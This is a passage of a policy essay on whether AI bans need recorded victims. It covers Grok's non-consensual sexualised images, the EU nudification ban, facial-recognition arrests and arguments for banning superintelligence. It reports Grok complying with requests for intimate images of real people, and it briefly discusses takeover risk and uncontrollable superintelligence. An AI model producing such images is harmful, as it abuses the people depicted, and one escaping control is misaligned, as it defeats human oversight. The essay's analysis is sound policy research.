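Conger and her colleagues at the *New York Times* ran two AI models over 525,000 of Grok's images, one to detect women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked some of the results by hand. They conservatively estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images and classed 12,995 as sexualised. It scaled this up to an estimated total of 3,002,712, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. CCDH's definition of "sexualised" matters more than chance, because it included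 anyone in underwear or swimwear.

Most of the people who made these images seem to have been men using other people's photographs. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 20,000 images that 8,500 users requested around the turn of the year. Where those users' profile pictures showed a face, software classed 83% of the faces as male. Some teenagers posted pictures of themselves and made harmless requests, such as to be shown as a ballerina, and men then replied with sexual requests.

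Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied what happened after X's restrictions. They sampled two million public conversations with Grok and could still retrieve an image from 50,041 of them. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reader confirmed that in 1,526 the user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. Only 839 users made these requests, and the nine most active made a fifth of them.

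| Study | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including in swimwear | 65% of images |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Intimate images of real people that a user explicitly requested | 3% of image conversations |

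Fontana and colleagues do not say whether abuse rose or fell after X's restrictions, because they used a stricter definition and had no comparable data from before the restrictions. The table therefore does not show that the restrictions cut the abuse by more than nine-tenths.

None of these studies counted victims. One woman may appear in a hundred images, and some images may show nobody real. Bouchaud's software recognised a public figure in only 6% of images, which suggests that most of the people shown were ordinary users or minor influencers. Fontana and colleagues classed 23% of targets as private individuals, but their model assigned people to the right category only 52% of the time. Their finding that about four in five targets looked female is more reliable.

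### What the law now forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists prohibited practices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material.

The EU bans the sale of programs like DeepNude, but its rule for general image generators like Grok is closer to a safety standard. The maker of a general generator breaks the law only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain forbidden images without significant technical changes and the company lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters and abuse detection. The safeguards do not have to stop every attempt, but they must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the abuse.

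The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €5 billion could owe up to €350 million, while a nudification start-up with a turnover of €2 million could owe at most €140,000.

The ban is also narrower than the scandal that led to it. It covers exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, but the law's recitals exclude realistic "partially nude depictions where intimate parts are not revealed". The ban therefore doesn't cover an ordinary bikini picture of an adult, even if she never agreed to it, although other laws may apply. CCDH's three million images include an unknown number of these pictures. Of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, only 42% involved a request to remove clothing or increase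 nudity, and some of those requests were only to open a shirt.

### Five steps from a record to a ban

To justify a ban from a record of harm, a legislator has to show that:

1. the harm occurred;
2. the AI system caused it;
3. it will recur;
4. a lesser rule would not suffice;
5. the ban would sacrifice little of value.

The Grok counts are strong evidence that harm occurred, but they do not prove it occurred on the scale that people often quote. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), describes about three million "non-consensual" images. An AI system wrote that summary, and CCDH had classified the images by what they showed, without establishing consent. Fontana and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of consent in how the requests were worded. In 57 of their 1,526 cases, the user claimed to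 be the person in the picture, and in the other 1,469 the user referred to someone else. Most of those other people probably had not consented. Some victims also objected in public, including a woman who told Grok to delete a picture immediately because she had not given permission.

Grok posted the images from its own account, so there is little doubt about which system made them. It is harder to know how many fake images would have existed without it. Some users would have gone elsewhere, but they would have had to find a nudification tool, upload a photograph, generate the image and publish it. Grok reduced all this to one reply. Its total output rose fourteenfold within days, and Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest deepfake forums hosted only 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok almost certainly created new victims rather than only drawing abusers away from other sites.

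Fontana and colleagues found new cases throughout a five-week period that began more than a month after X's restrictions. This is better evidence of recurrence than a single burst of images, since people might have lost interest once the joke was no longer new. The wider market has lasted for years. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) cites investigations that found over 100 nudification apps in Apple's and Google's stores.

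Counts of images cannot show whether a milder rule would have worked. A legislator has to look at what happened when someone tried one. In a 2024 audit described by Fontana and colleagues, Qiwei and colleagues reported non-consensual intimate images to X in two ways. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those reported as breaches of copyright. This suggests that a duty to remove images can work when a platform takes it seriously. Charging for image generation also reduced Grok's output considerably. A defender of milder rules could therefore argue that the EU should have enforced the Digital Services Act before passing a ban.

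Supporters of the ban can answer that removal comes too late, because others may have saved the picture. A 2024 directive on violence against women gives EU countries until June 2027 to make it a crime to create sexual deepfakes and publish them. That crime would not cover a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it to himself. The ban does not cover him either, because the AI Act exempts purely personal use of AI. But the ban does forbid companies to sell him a tool made for creating such images. This is a good argument, but it depends on how the laws work, not on the number of victims.

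The counts also don't show that the ban will work better than the milder rules. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect. One day is too short to judge a law, but Fontana and colleagues also cite a study by Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), which found that a new American law did not suppress activity on three forums where people make such images.

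The last step, assessing lost benefits, requires a judgement about what people use the system for. That judgement is easy for purpose-built nudification apps, because a realistic fake nude of someone who has not consented has almost no legitimate value. The law exempts images made with consent, some emergency medical uses and drawings that are not realistic. The judgement would have been much harder if the EU had wanted to ban Grok's image generator altogether, because about 97% of image conversations in the spring sample did not meet the researchers' definition of abuse, and a complete ban would have stopped those too.

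### Why records of harm have gaps

The Grok record is unusually good because the abuse happened in public. For most other harms, lawmakers rely on incident databases, whose editors or software collect reports of AI failures, mostly from the news. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that a case must pass to enter such a database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI's part in it, a record must survive, someone must report it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition of an incident.

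Small differences at each filter compound. Suppose a case involving a famous American chatbot has an 80% chance of passing each of the six filters, and a case involving an obscure credit-scoring system in a poor country has a 50% chance. The database will contain about 26% of the chatbot cases but less than 2% of the credit-scoring cases. Someone comparing the two totals would think the chatbot far more dangerous, even if both had hurt the same number of people.

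*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' own disclosures, warns that press-based databases over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of incident reports, does not generalize to all incidents because its database contains only a very small fraction of those in the media, almost all from articles in English. It also gives little weight to the number of articles about an incident, since one prolific volunteer often submits many of them.

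People who are harmed gradually are also easy to miss. A child who becomes dependent on a chatbot over two years may never experience an event that a journalist could report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children and finds no account by a child. Every account came from journalists, lawyers, regulators or companies.

Many victims do not know that AI was involved, or even that they are victims. A woman may never see the fake nude that a colleague made of her, and if she does, she may think it came from a hidden camera. This problem may be growing as abusers choose people they know. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 24,105 nudified items on the message board 4chan and found that 56% of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 5% in earlier studies. The earlier studies looked at other sites, which may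 explain part of the difference.

Companies could fill some of these gaps, but they are not always willing to. Fontana and colleagues asked X for data under the Digital Services Act, and X refused, so they set up accounts to collect public posts. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked AlgorithmWatch's research on the subject. If lawmakers wait for a record of victims before acting, a company has a reason to make the record hard to compile.

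### The same count can mean different rates

Even a complete count of victims doesn't include how many times people used the system. Suppose two photo-editing services each have 60 recorded fake nudes in a year. One is small and posts every picture publicly, so every case is recorded. The other is popular and private, and only one case in 5,000 is recorded, so its actual total is about 300,000.

| | Small public service | Large private service |
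|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 60 | 60 |
| Pictures edited | 20,000 | 60 million |
| Recorded cases per picture | 0.3% | 0.0001% |
| Cases that come to light | All | 1 in 5,000 |
| Actual cases | 60 | 300,000 |
| Actual cases per picture | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The two services look equally harmful if we count only recorded victims. Dividing by use makes the small one look 3,000 times worse, but correcting for unreported cases makes the large one look worse. A legislator who has only the first row cannot tell which of these three comparisons is right.

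A rise in recorded harm doesn't show what caused the rise. Mengesha and colleagues searched a database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Because some entries covered many people, they estimated two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Chatbots may have become more dangerous, more people may have used them, or journalists may have paid more attention. Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating harm and use separately, and giving no answer when the data are too poor.

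A record of victims leaves out the total number of uses, but this matters less when the use has no benefits. Every successful use of a purpose-built nudification app on someone who has not consented is an abuse, so legislators do not need to know the rate of harm. When a system helps most people and injures a few, they need the rate because a higher one strengthens the case for banning the system rather than repairing it.

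### Why the Dutch benefits scandal did not lead to a ban

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of defrauding the childcare benefit system. Many had made only small mistakes on a form but had to repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Families lost homes and jobs, and some marriages broke down. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, partly based on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how officials then examined the highest-scoring applications without knowing why they had scored so high. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", the data protection authority fined the tax authority for discriminatory processing, and the government resigned in January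 2021.

The EU was then about to draft its AI Act, so it had a good opportunity to ban AI systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits. Instead, the Act classed them as "high-risk", which means authorities may use them if they meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements do not apply yet. The law that introduced the nudification ban postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

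Causation is one explanation. The parents' suffering began years before the model was introduced, and much of it came from a law that demanded full repayment, officials who applied it harshly and courts that let them. If the tax authority had replaced the model with a lottery, the parents it picked would still have faced ruin, though foreigners would not have faced it more often than others. But causation cannot be the whole explanation, because a person also makes the harmful decision when typing a request into a nudification app.

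The possible benefits explain more. Every welfare state has to decide who qualifies for help, and a good AI system could find errors sooner or identify people who have not claimed what they are owed. The AI Act's recitals warn against hampering innovation in public administration. A rule short of a ban also looks more promising here than it does for nudification. An authority can remove nationality from a model and give officials the reasons for a score, whereas no improvement would make a non-consensual nude acceptable. Still, the need to check eligibility does not prove that AI is needed to do it. A supporter of a ban could fairly ask for evidence that these systems outperform clerks, and the number of Dutch victims is not evidence either way.

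Self-interest may also explain the difference. National governments use benefit systems and help to write EU law, whereas few politicians would want to defend makers of nudification apps. This explanation fits European Digital Rights' complaint that lawmakers recognise harms selectively, but it is hard to test, because governments could sincerely believe that their systems are useful. In either case, tens of thousands of well-documented victims were not enough to get the systems banned.

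### What did waiting cost?

Nobody knows how many people nudification harmed between the release of DeepNude in 2019 and the start of the ban almost seven and a half years later. The Telegram bot alone accounts for at least about 105,000 women. Grok's 1.8 million sexualised images of women would depict 180,000 women if each appeared in ten images on average, but only 18,000 if each appeared in a hundred. Many other services existed, so the total is probably at least in the hundreds of thousands.

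Waiting harmed fewer people than this total, because an earlier ban would have protected only some of them. Sensity found that most of the Telegram bot's users were in Russia and other former Soviet countries, where an EU law would have had little effect. A ban in the original AI Act is a more realistic comparison. It would have applied from February 2025, 22 months before the actual one, and companies would have faced fines by that August. xAI would then have had a strong reason to add safeguards before it released Grok's image editor in Europe, but a ban with today's wording would not have covered the ordinary bikini pictures of adults.

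Waiting also had some value, because lawmakers learned what to forbid. In 2019 they would probably have written a ban with DeepNude in mind, covering only programs whose purpose is to undress people. Such a ban might have missed Grok, which had many other purposes. The clause on general systems without adequate safeguards covers this case.

But lawmakers could have learned most of this sooner. When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, they already had the Telegram figures, the case of the girls in Almendralejo and Graphika's count of 24 million visitors. Even a rule that bans must wait for recorded harm would have allowed them to act then. Grok made the harm too widespread and visible for them to ignore, and the ban was in force less than a year after Musk posted his bikini picture.

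## Did earlier bans on AI uses wait for recorded victims?

The EU banned nudification after years of recorded victims, but most earlier bans on AI uses did not follow such a record. Of the eight practices that the EU has banned since 2 February 2025, only one had already led to repeated fines in several member states. San Francisco barred its agencies from using facial recognition 13 months before the first well-documented report of American police arresting the wrong person because of a false face match. Advocates of these bans usually argued that the practice violated a right or that such systems could not work as promised.

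### The eight practices the EU banned first

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, prohibited manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring by public authorities and most live facial recognition by police. Negotiators later added four more prohibitions. The table gives the main ground for each prohibition in the Act's recitals and what harm, if any, had been documented in Europe when the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

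| Banned practice | Ground in the recitals | European record in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Loss of free choice, leading to significant harm | Thin: no well-established victims |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | The same | Thin: an Italian order against a companion chatbot, based on risks to children |
| Social scoring | Discrimination, exclusion, loss of dignity | Thin: local systems, but no general score |
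| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Presumption of innocence | Some: Dutch police had scored children's risk of offending |
| Collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras for recognition databases | Mass surveillance, loss of privacy | Strong: three large fines for one company |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Weak science, discrimination, unequal power | Some: a Hungarian fine, mainly about a bank's customers |
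| Using biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexuality | None stated, though data protection authorities had cited discrimination | Thin: no prominent case |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Intrusion, deterrence of protest, biased errors | Some: police trials and a British court ruling |

The strong case is Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs of faces from websites and sold police forces a tool for searching them. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. Legislators therefore knew who was collecting the photographs, and that existing law had not stopped it because Clearview had no European office and rejected the regulators' authority. The regulators found that the company had collected people's biometric data without a legal basis, but they did not have to show that police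 had wrongly arrested anyone after a Clearview search.

The record on manipulation was much thinner. When Commission officials drafted that ban, their evidence included *Wired* and *Atlantic* articles about digital assistants. For children, they relied partly on a 2018 experiment by Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues, who asked seven- to nine-year-olds simple questions about the lengths of lines. The children got 87% right when alone but only 75% when a group of small robots gave wrong answers first. The experiment showed that robots could influence children, but no child was harmed. *AIA in-depth #2*, an analysis by the Dutch responsible-AI organisation ALLAI, concluded that the proposed ban covered only "a very rare and narrow set of practices".

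The ban on social scoring was "explicitly inspired by China", according to the legal scholar Nathan Genicot in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*. In 2014 the Chinese government announced a system that would rate every citizen's behaviour. In 2018 it blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy air tickets by people blacklisted for unpaid fines and other offences, but it never gave each citizen a single national score.

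Europe had similar schemes on a smaller scale. The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe planned to find vulnerable children by giving families points, such as 3,000 for a parent's mental illness and 300 for a missed dental appointment, but it never fully implemented the plan. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag possible welfare fraud, because the law behind it did not protect private life well enough. The court did not need to identify anyone SyRI had wrongly accused.

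Commission officials also rejected some bans for which campaigners had collected European cases. In 2021 they considered prohibiting predictive policing and AI that allocates social security, but decided that requirements such as data quality and human oversight would be enough. The EU later banned one narrow form of crime prediction but left benefit systems legal, despite the Dutch childcare scandal. A record of victims was therefore neither necessary for a ban nor enough to secure one. The Commission's summary of the eight prohibited practices, in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), refers to their "potential risks" to European values and fundamental rights.

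### San Francisco acted before the arrests came to light

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, approved its ban by eight votes to one on 14 May 2019, according to *Surveillance Legislation* (2019), a memo by the technology trade group sf.citi. The ordinance barred city departments from obtaining or using facial recognition, but companies and residents could still use it. The police had already stopped testing the technology, the Los Angeles Times reported in *San Francisco may ban use of facial recognition by police and city* (2019).

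The Board of Supervisors named no victims in its findings. In the amended *Administrative Code* (2019), it declared that facial recognition's "propensity" to endanger civil rights and civil liberties substantially outweighed its purported benefits, and predicted that the technology would "exacerbate racial injustice". Given the dates of the early arrests, the supervisors could have known little about wrongful arrests from false face matches.

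| Person arrested | Date of arrest | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ousmane Bah, New York | November 2018 | April 2019 (cause disputed) |
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey | February 2019 | December 2020 |
| Michael Oliver, Detroit | July 2019 | July 2020 |
| Robert Williams, Detroit | January 2020 | June 2020 |
| Kimberlee Williams, Oklahoma | June 2021 | 2026 |

Robert Williams's wrongful arrest was the first to become widely known. Detroit police held him for more than a day after software matched his driver's licence photo to a video of a shoplifter, as Dave (2020) reported in *U.S. activists fault face recognition in wrongful arrest for first time*. New Jersey police had arrested Parks three months before San Francisco's vote, but the public did not learn of it until 19 months after the vote.

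Bah is the only possible exception. Three weeks before the vote, he sued Apple, claiming that facial recognition in its stores had falsely connected him to thefts, according to The Washington Post's *Teen sues Apple for $1 billion, blames facial recognition at stores* (2019). The Register (2019) reported that Apple denied having introduced the technology across its stores. The supervisors may have heard of the lawsuit, but its claim was unproven and concerned a private company, and their ordinance would not cover private companies.

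Supporters of earlier bans had evidence other than recorded victims. In *SUPPORT for the Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance* (2019), the ACLU of Northern California and other civil-rights groups cited two studies of errors. In the first, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018) ran 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians through three commercial programs that guess a person's sex. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, so the study was only indirect evidence about police searches.

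The second study was closer to what police do. The ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of members of Congress with a database of booking photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members, about 5% of Congress. People of colour made up 39% of the false matches but only 19% of the members, which implies that the software wrongly matched about 11% of members of colour and 4% of other members. Amazon objected that the ACLU had accepted less certain matches than the company recommended for police work.

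The groups opposed government face surveillance "regardless of its accuracy" because the city could add it to existing street cameras and follow people to a bar, an abortion clinic or a protest. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also warned that even without the errors "we are at a precipice" of real-time tracking. Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer who helped draft the ordinance, cited China's use of the technology to control populations.

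The warning about errors proved correct. Lauren Yu and Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU list 14 publicly known cases in which American police wrongly arrested someone after relying on a false face match. Thirteen of the arrests came after San Francisco's vote. The AI Incident Database records another alleged case, in which a Kentucky detective relied on a false match to a Nebraska man. The software was rarely the only cause. Police arrested Oliver although he had full tattoo sleeves and the suspect did not, and they arrested Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results.

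Detroit, where police made three of the 14 arrests, adopted a milder rule than San Francisco's. To settle Robert Williams's lawsuit, its police agreed not to seek arrest warrants based only on a face match and a photo lineup. Daniel Castro of ITIF, who now opposes the superintelligence bill, took a similar position in 2019, when he wanted San Francisco to choose safeguards over prohibitions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019).

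Acting early also caused San Francisco a small problem. City-issued iPhones could unlock by recognising their users' faces, so departments that kept them were breaking the new law. The supervisors amended the law in December 2019.

### When the practice itself is the injury

In *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says the EU's list of banned AI practices covers those that "inherently violate fundamental rights". On this view, people have a complaint as soon as someone uses such a practice on them, even if they never lose a job or go to jail.

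European courts have ruled against surveillance without requiring proof that the intrusion on privacy caused further harm. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made telecommunications companies store records of everyone's calls, holding that an interference with privacy does not depend on whether the people concerned "have been inconvenienced in any way". In Britain, Ed Bridges sued South Wales Police over cameras that had probably scanned his face while he was shopping and again at a protest. The system had not matched him to any suspect, and the police deleted his data almost at once. The Court of Appeal still ruled the scanning unlawful in August 2020, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where.

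American courts apply a stricter test for injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims over those marks only from the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to someone else. It held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm. A European lawyer could count all 8,185 as victims, so the number of documented victims depends on what the law treats as an injury.

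This ground for a ban fits neither documented nor anticipated harm exactly. Someone can record each unlawful scan, but legislators can also object to scanning before anyone installs a camera. They need little evidence about consequences, but they do need an argument that the practice violates a right, and counting cases cannot settle disagreement about that.

The EU did not always apply the argument in full. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights allows governments to limit most rights when this is necessary and proportionate, but never to destroy a right's "essence". If live facial recognition did that, no benefit to policing could justify it. Yet the AI Act lets police use it to look for kidnapping victims, prevent imminent terrorist attacks and find people suspected of certain serious crimes, so legislators evidently thought they could weigh the intrusion against its benefits.

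It is easier to show that a use of AI violates rights than that a capability does. A police force that scans a crowd interferes with the people in it, whereas a laboratory that trains a powerful model may not yet have interfered with anyone. Supporters of banning a capability on this ground would have to argue that exposing people to a serious risk without their consent is itself a violation.

### When a class of systems fails for recurring reasons

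Critics can also object to a new system because it resembles others that have failed. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan developed this argument in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). Their term "predictive optimization" covers systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. One example is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

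Wang and her colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight consequential systems to study in detail. They found that the same seven criticisms applied to all eight, and that redesigning the systems would not easily remove the problems.

Some problems concern what the system predicts. A model may correctly predict that a defendant will miss a court date, but a text message might prevent this more cheaply than jail. Developers often lack data on the outcome they care about, so they predict something else. One American health system used predicted medical costs to decide which patients needed extra care. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the model underestimated how ill the Black patients were.

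The limits of the data cause other problems. A model trained in one place or period may fail in another, and it may make more errors for some groups. Many life outcomes are also hard to predict. In a competition that Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams used detailed records of more than 4,000 families to try to predict outcomes such as school grades and eviction. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

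The last two criticisms are that people may change their behaviour to get a better score, and that giving everyone a real chance to contest a decision takes up much of the time the system was meant to save.

Wang and her colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful before anyone uses it. They base this on the same failures recurring in eight existing systems, so the requirement does not depend on the new system having already harmed someone. But the eight systems were not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how often systems of this kind fail.

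A defender of prediction can reply that human decisions are poor too. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated how an algorithm would have handled bail cases in New York City. They estimated that judges could have jailed up to 42% fewer defendants with no increase in crime. A simulation is weaker evidence than a trial in real courts, but a developer could offer this sort of evidence to meet the burden of proof. The argument therefore gives more direct support to requiring proof of a system's worth than to a ban, which would exclude even a system that met the requirement.

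The EU came closest to this reasoning when it banned inferring emotions at work and in education, citing "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of the systems in a recital. A 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. Software that looks for scowls would therefore miss most anger, and it might mistake an employee's concentration for anger.

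Kapoor and Narayanan's position may seem to conflict with their objection to restricting AI because of anticipated catastrophe. They could answer that a court already owes a justification to anyone it jails because of a prediction. They could add that predictive systems have a record of failure, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence. People who favor restrictions to prevent catastrophe could accept the first point and say that a company owes the same justification to everyone it endangers.

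### Do rights groups use precaution themselves?

Some defenders of rights have explicitly appealed to precaution. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who monitors the EU's institutions, asked for a general ban on automatically recognising people in public places. Their leaders said in *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021) that the threat to freedom "calls for an immediate application of the precautionary approach".

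The two regulators gave their reasons in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). They described the effects of AI on individuals and society as "to a large extent, unexperienced", and thought that biometric identification would do "irreversible" damage to people's expectation of anonymity in public. Catastrophic-risk advocates similarly argue against waiting for experience when the loss would be irreversible. The regulators also wanted the AI Act to depend less on proof of harm. They objected that the draft ban on manipulation applied only where physical or psychological harm was at least likely, and feared that this condition could help make the ban "meaningless in practice". The final Act has a similar condition, requiring "significant harm" that is actual or reasonably likely.

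Campaigners made an argument similar to that of the public authorities. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had acknowledged that people might misuse his company's products and suggested that society would develop an "immune response". In January 2019 a coalition of rights groups told Amazon that it was "wholly irresponsible to wait" for that response, according to the ACLU (2019).

The groups' best reply is that they could already see how the harm would happen. A San Francisco police camera had misread Denise Green's licence plate and identified her car as stolen. Six officers forced her out of the car and onto her knees at gunpoint, and the city paid $500,000 to settle her lawsuits. The ACLU of Northern California and its allies cited the case to support their claim that surveillance without safeguards would hurt residents, adding, "We know this because it has already happened". The error studies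 gave the supervisors reason to expect false face matches, which could hurt someone in the same way because officers might again trust the machine and fail to check.

This reply works well for wrongful arrests, and later events confirmed it. It is weaker for tracking a whole city's population, because the example came from China, where the government faces fewer legal restraints. It hardly applies to the EU's ban on subliminal manipulation, because nobody had observed most of the steps by which such a system would cause serious injury.

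Rights groups that supported San Francisco's ban therefore cannot consistently argue that anticipated harm never justifies a prohibition. They can argue that legislators should act sooner when people have already seen most of the steps that lead to the harm, and that mistakes do less damage when a ban is narrow. San Francisco's ban applied only to city departments, most of which had no use for the technology, and the supervisors corrected its main drafting error within seven months.

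## Why do catastrophic-risk advocates want capabilities prohibited before any harm?

Catastrophic-risk advocates want governments to forbid companies to build superintelligence while it is still hypothetical, because they think legislators who fail to ban it might never get the chance to correct that mistake. San Francisco's supervisors, by contrast, were able to correct the main mistake in their ban within seven months.

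### The argument in four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligent AI might kill or permanently disempower humanity, and nobody could reverse that or learn from it.
2. A dangerous capability could appear and spread faster than a legislature can pass a law.
3. The threat of lawsuits would not make companies careful enough, because they could never pay for the damage.
4. Delaying superintelligence would cost less than the catastrophe it might prevent.

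The advocates conclude that governments should prohibit superintelligence before it harms anyone.

Irreversibility matters most because it strengthens the other premises. If people could recover from the worst outcome, a law passed too late for the first victims would still protect others, and a court could make the company compensate at least some of the victims. The claim about delay is the most disputed because it depends on how likely the disaster is and how much a ban would reduce the danger, and experts disagree about both. The argument can take probabilities into account, so it does not need maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is.

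### A disaster with no second attempt

Many safety rules exist because something went wrong. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, killing everyone on board, investigators blamed metal fatigue, and manufacturers made later passengers safer by changing how they built aircraft cabins. Catastrophic-risk advocates want capabilities prohibited before any harm because nobody would survive human extinction to learn from it.

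A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, compares superintelligence with the first nuclear test. Before the 1945 test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. The commentary argues that AI scientists are now reporting the opposite, since they know of no way to control a system more intelligent than themselves.

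This is a good reason to want an equivalent calculation before anybody builds superintelligence. But the physicists could do theirs because they understood how hot gases lose energy. AI researchers have no comparable theory, so they cannot calculate whether a disaster is likely.

A critic might add that smaller failures would come first and people would learn from them what to fix. The sponsors of the American bill treat this year's computer intrusions by AI agents as warnings of this kind. Advocates can reply that a system weak enough to be caught may reveal little about a stronger one, just as catching clumsy burglars reveals little about whether a museum could stop a skilled one.

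Only some of the disasters that the sponsors fear would be irreversible. Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call. Humanity survived Chernobyl, and engineers then modified other reactors of the same design. The case for acting before any disaster of that size has to rest more on the speed of AI progress and the limits of lawsuits than on irreversibility.

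### Could legislators act in time?

The EU's nudification ban took effect 11 months after Grok's users began making sexualised images in large numbers, which is quick for legislation. Advocates expect AI to change much more in 11 months than it does now, because companies increasingly use AI to build better AI. Researchers call the extreme case, in which AI improves AI without human help, *recursive self-improvement*.

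According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* by GovAI, a research organisation, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI was completing 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. GovAI thinks full automation could compress years of progress into months. In its *Technical primer*, the British government's AI Security Institute warns that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure what AI can do and test safeguards, but it also sees reasons why progress might slow.

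Dangerous capabilities could also spread quickly, because training methods keep getting more efficient. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continues, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today will take about 1.6 × 10^23 in four years, and a law that applies only to training runs of 10^25 or more will not cover it.

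Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also want to ban some research. The page *Why a research ban?* on their website explains that if people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, controls would have to become onerous and would fail sooner.

Kapoor and Narayanan also expect AI methods to spread, but they conclude that restrictions are brittle and that societies should invest in resilience. A ban that cannot stop a capability from spreading can only delay it. The delay is valuable if researchers can use it to learn how to control superintelligence, and the advocates' case depends on this as much as on the capability spreading quickly.

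### Why lawsuits might not deter the worst accidents

The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) when a government can rely on lawsuits and when it should set safety rules in advance. Lawsuits work better when companies understand their risks better than regulators do. They also tend to be cheaper to administer, because courts get involved only after an accident. Regulation works better when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for, or when victims may never manage to sue.

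Suppose an AI company is worth $50 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. A $400 million safety measure would halve that chance, saving society an average of $25 billion, half a percent of $5 trillion. But the company can't lose more than the $50 billion it has, so the measure would save it only $250 million on average. If the company cares only about money, it will not buy the measure.

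After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Tokyo Electric could not pay for the damage alone, and the Japanese government took control of the company the following year. Officials later put the total cost at more than 20 trillion yen, nearly $200 billion.

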